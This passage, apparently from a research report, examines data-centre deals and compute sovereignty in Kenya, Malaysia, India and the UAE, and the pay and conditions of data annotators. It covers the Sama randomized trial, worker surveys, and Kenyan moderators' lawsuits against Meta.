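Kenya offered renewable power. In May 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion investment there, including a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria that would start at 100 megawatts and could grow to 1 gigawatt. SAIIA reports that Kenya suspended the project in May 2026 because it would have used a third of the country's generating capacity.

That proportion fits the full gigawatt, since Kenya has a little over 3 gigawatts of generating capacity. The first phase would have used only about 3 percent of that capacity, so a lack of electricity does not fully explain why nothing was built. Bloomberg reported that the companies also wanted the Kenyan government to commit to paying for a fixed amount of computing every year, and that it could not give the guarantee they asked for. Cloud companies entering India can count on private customers, but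 in Kenya the government would have had to supply part of the demand as well as the site. If it declined, Microsoft and G42 could build elsewhere.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Powering AI in the Global South* (2024) argues that governments should jointly require data centre investors to reserve some computing for local users, add renewable power, and hire and train local staff. It warns that countries will otherwise compete by offering tax breaks and weak environmental rules. The institute gets much of its funding from the foundation of Larry Ellison, chairman of the cloud provider Oracle, but its advice would impose costs on companies like Oracle. Joint terms would suit countries that investors regard as interchangeable, but would have done less for Kenya, where the investors were already asking for more than the government could pay.

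Cassava Technologies, a company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, is trying to supply computing power to African customers. In 2025 it announced plans for 3,000 Nvidia processors in South Africa and another 12,000 in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria within about four years, at a cost of up to $720 million. The South African site came first, and there is little public evidence of working processors in the other four countries.

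Cassava already owns fibre cables and data centres in Africa, so it needs less from host governments than Microsoft did. But it depends on Nvidia, its supplier, commercial partner and, according to SAIIA, shareholder. US rules also affect it. The United States enforces chip licences for a group of countries that includes Egypt, and the 760-processor threshold for Chinese customers applies in Johannesburg as well as Johor.

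Kenya has also looked for partners that ask for less. In February 2026 it joined India and Italy in a partnership to bring voice-based AI services to African farms, clinics and schools. Roy Chaudhury (2026), in *India, Italy, and Kenya partner to drive sovereign AI adoption across Africa*, lists "affordable compute" among the resources the partners would share and sets out a goal of 100 "AI diffusion pathways" by 2030. The announcement does not specify a funding amount or number of chips. Voice services in local languages need far less computing than training frontier models, so a modest contribution could still be useful.

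### What each host had to offer

| Host | What it offered | Announced plan | Computing set aside for local users | Built by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Capital, energy, alignment with Washington | 5 gigawatts, first phase $30 billion | Reportedly a fifth of imported chips for G42 | 200 megawatts |
| India | Market size, engineers, tax relief | Public pool of chips, plus $32.5 billion from Google and Microsoft | The whole public pool, none known at the foreign sites | Pool in use, large foreign sites mostly unfinished |
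| Malaysia | Land, power, access to Chinese demand | RM123.5 billion approved in nine months | No general requirement | About 1.4 gigawatts |
| Kenya | Geothermal power | $1 billion, 100 megawatts at first | None known | Nothing at Olkaria |
| Cassava's host countries | African customers, existing cables and buildings | 15,000 processors, up to $720 million | Most of it, since Cassava sells mainly to Africans | South African site |

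Malaysia's land and power attracted data centres but did not secure its supply of chips. Only the UAE obtained an exemption from US chip licensing, and it combined capital with military cooperation and a break with Chinese AI companies. India did not need an exemption because the United States does not enforce chip licence requirements for it.

### Who controls a "sovereign" data centre

Companies and governments often call a data centre sovereign if it is located in the country and keeps data there. A Stanford survey of products described as sovereign, cited by SAIIA, found that most change the form of dependence on foreign suppliers without ending it. Control depends on who can stop the service and how soon the customer would notice.

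A supplier can cut off cloud software overnight, whereas a ban on new chips works slowly because the installed ones keep running as long as there are spare parts. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refinery partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara lost access to its email and data, although it was an Indian company and had paid for its licences. Microsoft restored the service about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. Microsoft has a business in India to protect, like the card companies that obeyed the central bank's storage order.

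Lenders can also stop a project. A Malaysian banker told Teoh that no lender would lend to a company once the United States began investigating it. The owner of a sovereign data centre may therefore follow American rules closely even where its own country's law does not require it.

A government can reduce some of these risks without making its own chips. It can own the building and the machines, use software that its staff can run without a supplier's permission, keep spare parts, and hold the encryption keys. Each of these measures costs money. India's pool is a cheaper compromise in which private companies keep the chips but the government sets the terms of access. A government may reasonably accept more dependence for an ordinary website than for tax or hospital records.

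### Open-weight models as an outside option

A government that cannot train a frontier model can download an open-weight one. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest available, and Amazon's Ergo is the leading American one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi was about three months behind the best closed models in early December and Ergo about six. The gap may differ for a ministry that needs Swahili or Quechua, since most benchmarks test English, mathematics and programming.

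Downloading a model costs little, but running it requires expensive hardware. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter occupies one byte. A server with eight Nvidia H200 processors has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory, barely enough to hold it. Renting that server at an assumed $2.50 per processor per hour costs about $175,000 a year, whether or not anyone uses it. Smaller models can run on a single processor but handle difficult questions less well.

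Suppose a ministry wants an AI assistant for its staff. A cloud company's closed model is worth $2 million a year to the ministry and costs the company $600,000 a year to supply. If the ministry has no alternative, the two sides split the $1.4 million gain equally, so the price is $1.3 million a year.

The ministry could instead run an open model by renting four servers for about $700,000 and spending $300,000 on engineers. The open model is a little worse, so it is worth only $1.8 million to the ministry. After the $1 million cost, the ministry would be $800,000 better off than with no assistant, and this is now its outside option. The table applies the two bargaining models from the earlier annotation example.

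| Ministry's alternative | Cost of the alternative | Value of the outside option | Closed model's price (equal split of surplus) | Closed model's price (alternating offers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $0 | $1.3 million | $1.3 million |
| Run an open model itself | $1 million | $800,000 | $900,000 | $1.2 million |
| The same, but chips are scarcer | $1.3 million | $500,000 | $1.05 million | $1.3 million |
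| Buy access to an open model from a rival company | $600,000 | $1.2 million | $700,000 | $800,000 |

A ministry can save money without leaving its cloud company if its threat to leave is believable. It gains most when a rival company offers the same open model the ministry could run itself, because the rival can spread the cost of servers and engineers over many customers, while the ministry's own servers would often be idle at night. If chips become scarcer, the threat weakens, and in a bargaining model with alternating offers it then has no effect on the price. US export licensing for chips can therefore raise what a government pays for a closed model even if the government never imports a chip.

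Open models also give a government more freedom to change how its assistant behaves, since its engineers can train the model further. But the government still depends on the original developer for the next version. SAIIA reports that Chinese companies have started to hold back their best systems. These companies give models away for commercial and political reasons, and no contract obliges them to continue.

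A government may also face pressure not to use the Chinese alternative. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would run DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later, while US officials were warning companies that using Huawei's AI chips could violate export controls. Running a Chinese model on American chips provokes less opposition but leaves the chip supply under American control.

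The November rule could weaken this option further. Chinese developers have rented chips in South-east Asia, and if they lose access to those chips, their free models may improve more slowly. The ministry could keep using its current copy, but if that copy fell far enough behind to be worth only $1.5 million, the outside option would shrink to $500,000, the same effect as a $300,000 rise in the cost of running it.

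## Pay and conditions in annotation work: surveys, interviews and a randomized trial

An annotator's alternative is whatever other work she can find. This is much harder to measure than a ministry's alternatives to a commercial AI model, which the ministry can price using the rates cloud companies publish for chips. Researchers also have no reliable count of how many people do annotation.

### Estimates of the workforce

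The most quoted figure comes from the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023), which estimated that there were 154 million to 435 million "online gig workers." Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* presents this as a range for "data laborers." But the estimate includes web developers, designers, translators and anyone else who finds paid work through an online platform. The sociologist Casilli points out in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (2023) that it combines freelancing with microtasks, small jobs that take seconds or minutes.

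The lower figure covers registered workers and is based on data scraped from platforms and estimates of the platforms' web traffic. It excludes China. The higher figure is extrapolated from an online survey in 17 countries and includes about 300 million people who do gig work only as a secondary or marginal activity.

A later note, the World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?*, estimates that 156.4 million people do microtasks. This category is still much broader than annotation, since it includes liking social media posts and clicking links to push a website up the search rankings. On the large platform that the World Bank studied, 56 percent of the workers surveyed spent less than ten hours a week on microtasks and earned less than a quarter of their income from them.

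Narrower counts are much smaller. The National's *AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025) reports that nearly 200,000 people in the United States earned money from annotation, according to a study commissioned by the annotation company Scale AI. Pidoux and colleagues know of no official statistics on data workers in Africa.

Where annotators work is also uncertain. In 2023, 84 percent of users on the World Bank's platform came from low- and middle-income countries. South Asia accounted for much of the growth, and sub-Saharan Africa had relatively few users. But a count of platform accounts would miss the many African annotators who work in the offices of outsourcing firms such as Sama.

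### The trial at Sama

The best evidence on what an annotation job is worth to a worker comes from Nairobi. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, followed 1,115 people who had applied for Sama's free ten-day course in digital work, with five hours of classes a day. Applicants were aged 18 to 35, had finished secondary school and spoke English. About 60 percent were unemployed.

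The researchers randomly divided the applicants into three groups. They turned away 281, who served as the control group. Another 286 took the course but could not apply for jobs at Sama. The remaining 548 took the course and got a referral to Sama, where they still had to pass the usual interviews. This group was larger partly because Sama had won a big contract and for three months wanted every trainee to be eligible for a job. Interviewers phoned the participants about 16 months after the first survey and again after two and a half years.

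| After two and a half years | Control group | Training only | Training and job referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings | 13,440 shillings (about $130) | 15 percent higher, but not statistically significant | 37 percent higher |
| Unemployment | 30 percent | No significant change | 10 percentage points lower |
| Weekly hours of work | 27 | No significant change | 6 more |

Earnings rose by 37 percent, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 15 to 59 percent. Much of the gain came from having more work. Hours rose by 22 percent, so average earnings per hour rose by only about 12 percent. People with a referral also rated their lives half a point higher on a ten-point scale and were more likely to have a savings account.

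Women with a referral earned 60 percent more than women in the control group, while the gain for men was 26 percent. The gains were closer in shillings, at about 6,100 for women and 4,400 for men, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Women in the control group earned much less than men, so a similar gain was a larger percentage of their income.

Only about half of the people with a referral ever worked at Sama, so the 37 percent is an average over those who did and those who didn't. Atkin and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who actually worked there. After 16 months these workers had clearly gained. After two and a half years the earnings estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but their unemployment was still significantly lower.

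The people who received only training had slightly worse outcomes than the control group after 16 months. Atkin and colleagues think the course made them hope for a technical job, so they turned down other work while they waited. Most of the men eventually settled for jobs outside the industry, while the women's earnings did not recover in the same way. The course should have helped more if many other employers in Nairobi had wanted annotators, so annotation skills seem to have given these applicants few alternatives to Sama.

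The pandemic affected the results too. About a fifth of the final interviews took place after Kenya imposed Covid-19 restrictions in March 2020, when Sama's staff could work from home and many other Kenyans lost income. Among people interviewed before the restrictions, the referral group earned 27 percent more than the control group, and the training-only group earned 18 percent more. Neither the training-only group's gain nor the difference between the two trained groups was statistically significant. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that training with a referral helped than that training alone had no effect.

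Missing interviews are a smaller problem for the final results. At 16 months the response rate in the referral group was about 30 percentage points lower than in the control group, because people with jobs were harder to reach during the day. Interviewers then began calling outside working hours, and by the final survey the response rate was around 85 percent in both groups.

### Why a good job can come with little power

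The trial compared people who were given a chance at a Sama job with people who were not. It did not vary the wage, the contract or the workers' ability to negotiate, so it cannot show whether workers got a fair share of what clients paid. In the bargaining model, a worker accepts any job that beats her outside option, even if the employer keeps nearly all of the surplus. A large gain from being hired may even mean her bargaining position is weak, because she would lose a lot by quitting.

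Sama's pay averaged $301 a month including benefits, or about $1.50 an hour for 22 nine-hour shifts. The monthly figure was about 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage and more than twice the control group's average earnings, which include people with no income. Defenders of outsourcing can therefore cite the trial to show that these jobs reduce poverty, though critics can accept that result and still object to the pay.

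The trial also took place while Sama was hiring. People who left one at a time still reported higher earnings than the control group, which suggests that their experience was useful elsewhere. But they chose when to leave, so this comparison is not randomized. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, points out that nobody has measured what happens when 1,108 workers with the same skills look for jobs in the same month, as they had to after Sama lost its contract with Meta in 2026. Sama's own surveys of former workers cannot fill this gap, since an outside audit in 2016 found that only 32 percent of the former workers it sampled had completed one.

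### What OpenAI paid Sama

Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine in January 2023 that OpenAI had signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Sama's workers labelled passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech so that OpenAI could train a filter to keep such material out of ChatGPT. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, while the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax, depending on seniority and performance.

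Sama said OpenAI's hourly rate covered buildings, benefits, team leaders and quality checkers as well as wages, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour. Even so, doubling the reported take-home pay would have added only about 11 to 16 percent to the rate, before tax, which OpenAI could have afforded. The workers' pay probably depended more on what they could earn elsewhere than on how much OpenAI valued the filter.

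Sama ended the work in early 2022, ahead of schedule, which stopped the workers' exposure to the material. According to Vota, most of the roughly three dozen workers moved to lower-paid projects, and others lost their jobs.

### Surveys and testimony from Kenya

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 134 Kenyan data workers, conducted through a workers' collective's messaging channel. The most common pay range was $200 to $300 a month, and about half of the respondents worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Two-thirds saw graphic material at work, including 60 people who saw it every day. Workers who saw more of it did not earn more, even after adjusting for hours and experience.

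More than half of the respondents said they had worked directly for a large technology company, and 51 named OpenAI. Many may instead have worked for outsourcing firms that served these companies. Pidoux and colleagues had the same difficulty in their survey, in which some people selected both Facebook and an outsourcing firm as their employer.

The survey by Pidoux and colleagues provides more detail on contracts, but 78 of its 81 respondents were content moderators and 67 were unemployed when they answered. Of the 63 who described their contracts, 15 had contracts shorter than three months and seven had none. Nearly all these short contracts were at Sama, which often renewed them several times. An employer can get rid of a worker on such a contract by letting it expire, so complaining is risky.

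Respondents also worked longer than their contracts required. Of those who answered, 44 percent had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 61 percent worked that long. Pay was usually between $251 and $500 a month. When asked about problems at work, 86 percent reported high emotional stress, 83 percent feared reprisals for speaking up, and 67 percent mentioned strict confidentiality agreements.

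Pay looks low in these surveys, which compare it with a national average of $540 to $590 a month, but high in the trial, which compared Sama's pay with what similar applicants were earning. The applicants' earnings are a better guide to their outside options. J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya* reports that 84 percent of Kenyan jobs were informal in 2018, so many young people could not expect an ordinary salaried job. J-PAL gives an official unemployment rate of 16 percent for people aged 20 to 24 in 2019, while Wilson and colleagues cite 67 percent for people aged 15 to 34, so the two figures must use very different definitions.

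Fairwork, a project based at the University of Oxford, rates companies on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) reports that Sama at first met the threshold for none of the five. Pidoux and colleagues report that Fairwork found "a broader culture of fear" at Sama, though Sama's managers engaged with the findings and promised improvements. Such a rating gives clients a reason to ask for changes, but a company can write a good policy without following it.

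*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* instead uses European data protection law to obtain moderators' employment contracts. Contracts do not depend on anyone's memory, and employers cannot easily dispute them, but they do not show unpaid overtime or what supervisors say to workers who miss targets.

Testimony can explain harm that a questionnaire records only as a ticked box. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which Milagros Miceli and colleagues launched in 2024, workers in Kenya, Venezuela and other countries investigate their own workplaces. One contributor, Michael Geoffrey Asia, is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes how Asia spent eight hours a day labelling pornography and then worked a second job writing sexual messages as the human behind chatbots. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic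 stress, and could no longer be intimate with his wife.

Accounts like his show that such harm occurs but not how often. None of these surveys included a clinical assessment or a comparison with similar people in other jobs, so they cannot measure how much the work increased the risk of mental illness. The trial had a comparison group, but the projects it describes are mostly image tagging and data classification, so the gains it found in life satisfaction are weak evidence about people who label abuse all day.

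### Platform workers in other countries

On the platform the World Bank studied, the average task paid less than 15 cents. Tasks in the United States paid at least three times as much as those in Bangladesh, partly because clients can restrict better tasks to certain countries. The World Bank argues that workers in poorer countries could still earn more than the minimum wage, since over 90 percent of tasks take about ten minutes or less. At 15 cents each, ten-minute tasks pay 90 cents an hour and two-minute tasks pay $4.50, if workers never have to wait between tasks.

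The International Labour Organization's *Digital Labour Platforms and the Future of Work* (2018) surveyed 3,500 workers in 75 countries and found that for every hour of paid work, they spent 20 minutes on unpaid activities such as searching for tasks and taking qualification tests. Counting this time reduced average earnings from $4.43 to $3.29 an hour.

Platforms may also refuse to pay for finished work. In 2023 the Washington Post interviewed 36 people in the Philippines who had worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI, and 34 of them said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled a payment. Reporters may hear from dissatisfied workers first, so these interviews do not show how common the problem was among all Remotasks workers.

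For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) spent eight months with platform workers in Bangladesh and interviewed 34 people, 15 of whom did annotation. Many regarded platform work as a prestigious technology job, but they complained of low pay, unreliable payments and rating systems that penalized them for taking time off. Some used borrowed identity documents and software that hides a computer's location to pose as Americans, which suggests they expected clients to treat Bangladeshis worse.

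Secrecy agreements also made it harder for workers to move to better jobs. Clients forbade some workers from including finished projects in their portfolios and threatened legal action if they claimed credit. An annotator with three years of experience may therefore look like a beginner to the next client and have less bargaining power, even if her skills are in demand.

Some platforms pay much better. Karya, which gives language and annotation tasks to people in rural India, pays about 20 times the minimum wage, according to the World Bank. It had reached 35,000 people by 2024, but has capped each person's total earnings at about $1,500 so that others can take part. Karya's founders chose this rate without workers having to bargain for it. The rate shows that some clients will pay far more than the market requires, though perhaps only for a small part of the work they need.

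How researchers recruit workers affects their findings. Two-thirds of respondents to the World Bank's platform survey had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with eight of the 34 people in the Bangladeshi study.

| Study | Participants | Recruitment | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkin and colleagues | 1,115 applicants in Nairobi | Applications to Sama's course | Only people who wanted this kind of work |
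| Wilson and colleagues | 134 workers in Kenya | Messaging channel of a workers' collective | Too many organized workers |
| Pidoux and colleagues | 81 workers, mostly in Kenya | Network of a moderators' union | Too many former moderators, especially from Sama |
| World Bank | More than 1,000 platform workers | Paid task on the platform, in English | Misses people who quit or don't read English |
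| Rahman and Sultana | 34 workers and trainers in Bangladesh | Training centres, charities, social media and referrals | Too many men and people linked to training centres |

Samples recruited through unions probably overstate how common bad experiences are, because people with a grievance have more reason to join and respond. But current employees who fear dismissal may stay silent, and some of them may have the worst conditions. The survey results are still consistent on long hours, secrecy and modest pay, and employers' contracts can confirm some of this.

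### AI feedback, automatic checks and specialists

Demand for annotation has changed since Sama worked for OpenAI, because language models can now do some of the simplest labelling. In *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (2023), Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues had ChatGPT and online workers classify tweets and news articles. ChatGPT was more accurate on most tasks and cost less than a third of a cent per label.

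Models can also supply preference data. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model which of two answers better followed a written principle, then used its choices to train another model to be harmless. They still used human judgements to train it to be helpful. For mathematics and programming, developers can use software to check answers and reward the model for correct ones, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when training R1.

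Developers also use models to write training text. Wilson and colleagues report that about 40 percent of the roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train Microsoft's Phi-4 were synthetic.

Developers still need people to write difficult problems and judge answers that software cannot check, and they increasingly hire specialists such as doctors, lawyers and programmers. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI laid off about 500 general annotators and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. AI for Social Impact's newsletter *Deep Dive* reports that Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, manages more than 30,000 contractors and pays them over $2 million a day. That averages about $67 each, compared with about $14 for a day's work at Sama around 2020, though Mercor's average may include people who worked only part of the day.

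The higher pay makes it hard to tell from companies' revenue whether annotation jobs are disappearing. Oxford Economics (2025), in the study for Scale AI, expects the American annotation market to grow from $2.7–5 billion in 2024 to $10.3–19 billion in 2030. However, a client that replaces four Sama annotators with one Mercor contractor spends more but employs fewer people.

Routine work continues. In the survey by Wilson and colleagues, 120 of the 134 respondents had labelled data, and half had moderated content. Melbourne Law School's *An AI job boom?* (2026) still describes a growing workforce whose work is often low-paid and repetitive. But these sources cannot show how many people have left the industry, and nobody appears to have followed a large group of annotators through the change.

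Some of the work has moved from labelling existing material to producing new material. Ego4D, a research dataset, contains 3,670 hours of video that 923 people recorded from their own point of view to train AI systems. Companies developing robots have also paid workers in India to film themselves folding towels. Such recording work may replace some of the lost labelling jobs, but almost anyone with a camera can do it, so it gives workers little more bargaining power than labelling did.

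Automation can lower pay even where people keep their jobs, as the earlier example of an annotation contract worth 100 shows. If an AI system that labels data raises the buyer's outside option from 80 to 90, the supplier's share falls from 12.5 to 7.5 under an equal split of the surplus, and from 20 to 10 under alternating offers.

Specialists are in a better position to bargain. Suppose a doctor could earn 30 by seeing patients instead, and the buyer's best substitute for her is worth 40. She would get 45 under an equal split and 50 under alternating offers. The American annotators Scale AI studied also had good alternatives. The company reports that 84 percent had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 percent were also working elsewhere, studying or caring for someone.

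Kenya, India and the Philippines have plenty of doctors and programmers who could do specialist annotation work, if clients do not limit it to residents of richer countries. Most participants in the Sama trial had no such profession. When Scale AI closed Remotasks to workers in Kenya and several other countries in March 2024, its Kenyan annotators lost one of their main alternatives to firms like Sama.

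## Kenyan workers' unions and lawsuits, 2019 to 2026

Workers in Nairobi who cannot easily find another job have tried to improve the one they have by organizing and by going to court. The main lawsuits concern content moderators rather than annotators, but Sama employed both groups to work for Meta. If a court holds Meta responsible for outsourced moderators, annotators could use the same argument against an AI developer.

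### Daniel Motaung's organizing and lawsuit

Daniel Motaung, a South African, moved to Nairobi in early 2019 to moderate Facebook posts for Sama. Within months he and more than 100 colleagues formed a group, the Alliance, demanded better pay and conditions, and threatened to strike within a week, as Time magazine reported in 2022. Sama sent executives from San Francisco and suspended Motaung, and the strike never happened. The company then dismissed him, accusing him of bullying colleagues and putting its relationship with its client at risk.

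Sama had recruited people for a scarce skill, reading languages such as Amharic and Somali, and could not have replaced them all in a week. But many were foreigners whose work permits depended on their jobs. They could not risk a long strike, because if it failed they could have lost their right to stay in Kenya.

In May 2022 Motaung sued Sama and two Meta companies, one American and one Irish, on behalf of himself and other current and former moderators. He alleged poor working conditions, unfair labour practices and violations of their constitutional rights. Sama replied that it had dismissed him lawfully and that a foreigner living outside Kenya had no right to bring the case, according to the summary of *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024) by Kenya Law, the state publisher of court decisions.

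### The dismissals of 2023

On 10 January 2023 Sama's managers called the Facebook moderators to a meeting and told them that Meta did not want to renew its contract. All 260 would lose their jobs. Meta was moving the work to Majorel, a Luxembourg-based outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. Some of the moderators applied there and said Majorel turned them down because they had worked for Sama.

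Forty-three moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel in March, and the number of plaintiffs later grew to about 185. They argued that the redundancy was a sham because the work still existed, and that Meta and Sama were retaliating for Motaung's lawsuit. *Big win in Kenya!*, by Foxglove, a British legal group that supports the moderators, describes the refusals to hire them as effectively a blacklist.

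In Kenya Law's *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), each of the 183 petitioners sought 20 million shillings for violations of constitutional rights, 20 million for damage to mental health and 10 million for unfair labour practices. Those whom Majorel had refused to hire sought another million. The petitioners also claimed lifelong treatment and back pay based on a salary of 400,000 shillings a month, compared with the 60,000 in Motaung's contract. They wanted the same psychological support that Meta provides at its headquarters, and a notice at work confirming their right to form a union.

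The fixed sums come to 51 million shillings per person, or about $70 million for 183 people. Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* gives a figure of $1.6 billion, more than 20 times as much. Back pay and medical care could hardly explain the gap, so the larger figure may come from a later version of the claim or may be a mistake.

### Whether a Kenyan court can try Meta

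Meta asked the labour court to remove it from both cases, saying it had no office in Kenya, did not trade there and had no contract with any moderator. "We (Meta) are not the employer and we are going to show that," its lawyer said, according to Nation's *Facebook owner Meta set to appeal ruling on being sued in Kenya*. If the court had agreed, the moderators could have sued only the outsourcing firms.

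Judge Jacob Gakeri ruled on Motaung's case in February 2023. Someone who sues a company outside Kenya must first get the court's permission to deliver the papers abroad. Motaung had given them to a Kenyan law firm that had replied to his letters on Meta's behalf. Gakeri held that this was not enough, and that Motaung had not proved the Meta companies were registered to do business in Kenya. He was therefore "not satisfied" that the court had jurisdiction over them yet. But he refused to remove them from the case because only a trial could establish whether Meta had assigned and supervised the work, according to Kenya Law's *Motaung v Samasource Kenya EPZ Ltd t/a Sama & 2 others* (2023). He gave Motaung a chance to deliver the papers properly.

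The larger group had obtained permission from the start, so Judge Mathews Nduma Nderi could go further in April 2023. Meta had argued that Kenya's constitution does not apply to foreign companies. Nderi answered that the alleged violations took place in Kenya, in a workspace Meta provided, whether physical or virtual. He also held that a worker can bring a constitutional rights claim against someone with "control and authority" over her, even if they have no contract.

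This makes control over the work the main fact to prove. The moderators said that Meta wrote the rules they applied, sent posts directly to their screens, timed their work and set their targets. Mahlet Yilma, an Ethiopian who had applied for a job as a call centre agent, said in a sworn statement that she had to judge 500 to 1,000 items a day. At 1,000 items, she would have had less than 30 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Annotators who label data through a client's software under the client's guidelines could describe their work similarly.

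### A provisional win that brought little money

In June 2023 another labour judge, Byram Ongaya, made the strongest finding against Meta so far, holding that Meta was the moderators' principal employer and that Sama was its agent. The jobs were not redundant, because Meta still needed moderators and had hired another firm to supply them. Sama had also given two different reasons for the dismissals. It told staff at the meeting that Meta was leaving, then wrote afterwards that Sama had decided to concentrate on annotation.

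Ongaya used safety law as well as employment law. He treated Meta as the owner and occupier of a digital workplace, with duties like those a factory owner has to the people inside. In *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (Kenya Law, 2023), he ordered Meta and Sama to stop the dismissals until the case was decided and to provide proper medical and psychiatric care, and he forbade retaliation.

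These were interim orders, which a judge can make before the evidence is tested at trial if a claim looks likely to succeed. They did not keep the moderators' wages coming. The moderators asked the court to punish Meta for not paying, but in December 2023 Nderi found that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" broken the order, according to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023). Foxglove collected donations for the moderators' living expenses. This helped their bargaining position by letting them wait longer, though still not nearly as long as Meta could.

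Ongaya had urged both sides to negotiate, but the talks collapsed in October 2023, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused Meta of insincerity. Meta had settled a similar dispute in the United States in 2020, agreeing to pay $52 million to moderators who had sued over exposure to disturbing posts, according to the Associated Press. It could not argue there that the courts lacked jurisdiction over it.

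According to Bizcommunity's *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court*, Meta says it requires its partners to provide industry-leading conditions, and Sama says it always followed Kenyan law and offered mental health services. Majorel declined to comment on the case.

### The Court of Appeal and the postponed rulings

Meta appealed in both cases, and three Court of Appeal judges rejected the appeals on 20 September 2024. Meta wanted the judges to treat jurisdiction as a purely legal question and settle it before a trial. The judges replied that Meta's objection depended on disputed facts, including whether it does business in Kenya over the internet and whether it employed the moderators. Meta had not filed a sworn statement supporting its version of these facts. The judges also said that a court should throw out a claim without a trial only if the claim is plainly hopeless.

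Meta therefore has to defend itself in Kenya, but the judges did not find that it had broken any law. They deliberately left the question of who employed the moderators for the trial, so the moderators cannot treat Ongaya's answer as final.

Mutemi's argument about Meta's presence in Kenya could matter for other technology companies. She told the appeal judges that Facebook has millions of Kenyan users, earns money from them and pays Kenya's digital service tax. If Kenya promised the United States not to impose such a tax, as Malaysia has done, Kenyan workers might lose useful evidence that a foreign company does business in the country.

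| Date | Case | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2023 | Motaung | Meta stays in the case, but Motaung must get permission to deliver the papers abroad |
| 20 April 2023 | Dismissed moderators | The labour court has jurisdiction over Meta, even without a direct contract |
| 2 June 2023 | Dismissed moderators | Meta provisionally found to be the principal employer, dismissals halted |
| 7 December 2023 | Dismissed moderators | Meta not in contempt over unpaid wages |
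| 20 September 2024 | Both | Meta's appeals rejected, employment question left for trial |
| 12 February 2026 | Both | Expected rulings postponed, no new date given |

In December 2024 the moderators' lawyers filed medical evidence. Ian Kanyanya, a senior psychiatrist at Kenyatta National Hospital, had examined 144 moderators and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder, which he classed as severe or extremely severe in 81 percent of them. This is stronger evidence of illness than the surveys of data workers, because a doctor made the diagnoses. But everyone he examined was suing, and he had no comparison group, so the results cannot show how common the disorder is among moderators in general. Meta's lawyers can also argue that other experiences caused some of the illness, since several moderators had fled wars.

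Nderi was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed the rulings. One of the moderators, Naftali Wambalo, called the delay "a profound failure of the judicial promise," and allAfrica reports that the group was considering an appeal to the chief justice to speed up the case. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026, more than four years after Motaung sued. Delay favours Meta even if it eventually loses, because the moderators have less and less money to continue and Meta has had time to move the work elsewhere.

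### A union for moderators and an association for annotators

About 150 workers founded the African Content Moderators Union in Nairobi in May 2023. According to Computer Weekly, it wants to represent annotators and online task workers as well as moderators. One of its organizers, Richard Mathenge, had led a Sama team that labelled text for OpenAI, so the union connected moderation and data labelling from the beginning.

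Annotators also have their own organization, the Data Labelers Association, which launched in early 2025 and gained more than 300 members in its first week. It campaigns for fair pay and mental health support. Many of its members find work through online platforms instead of working in an outsourcing firm's office.

Neither organization appears to have signed a collective agreement with an employer. Kenyan law requires an employer to bargain with a registered union only if most of the employees the union could represent have joined. That majority is hard to reach at a firm that relies on short contracts. Sama also wanted workers to move on within two years, as Vota notes, so a union there would have had to keep recruiting new members. Platform workers, as contractors, may have no employer with a duty to bargain.

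Unions have done better at Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company that signed an agreement in 2023 letting its 40,000 workers in Colombia organize. Its large operation there served many clients, so losing one would not end the business. A Kenyan union at Sama had to worry that any demand might drive away a client and end the whole business.

In June 2026 a Kenyan court ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at the workplaces they serve. The Central Organization of Trade Unions (COTU), Kenya's main union federation, welcomed the ruling (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*). It should help outsourced cleaners and machine operators in factories whose permanent staff already have an agreement. It does less for annotators, because their clients are usually abroad and have no Kenyan agreement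 that could cover them.

### Smart glasses and Meta's exit

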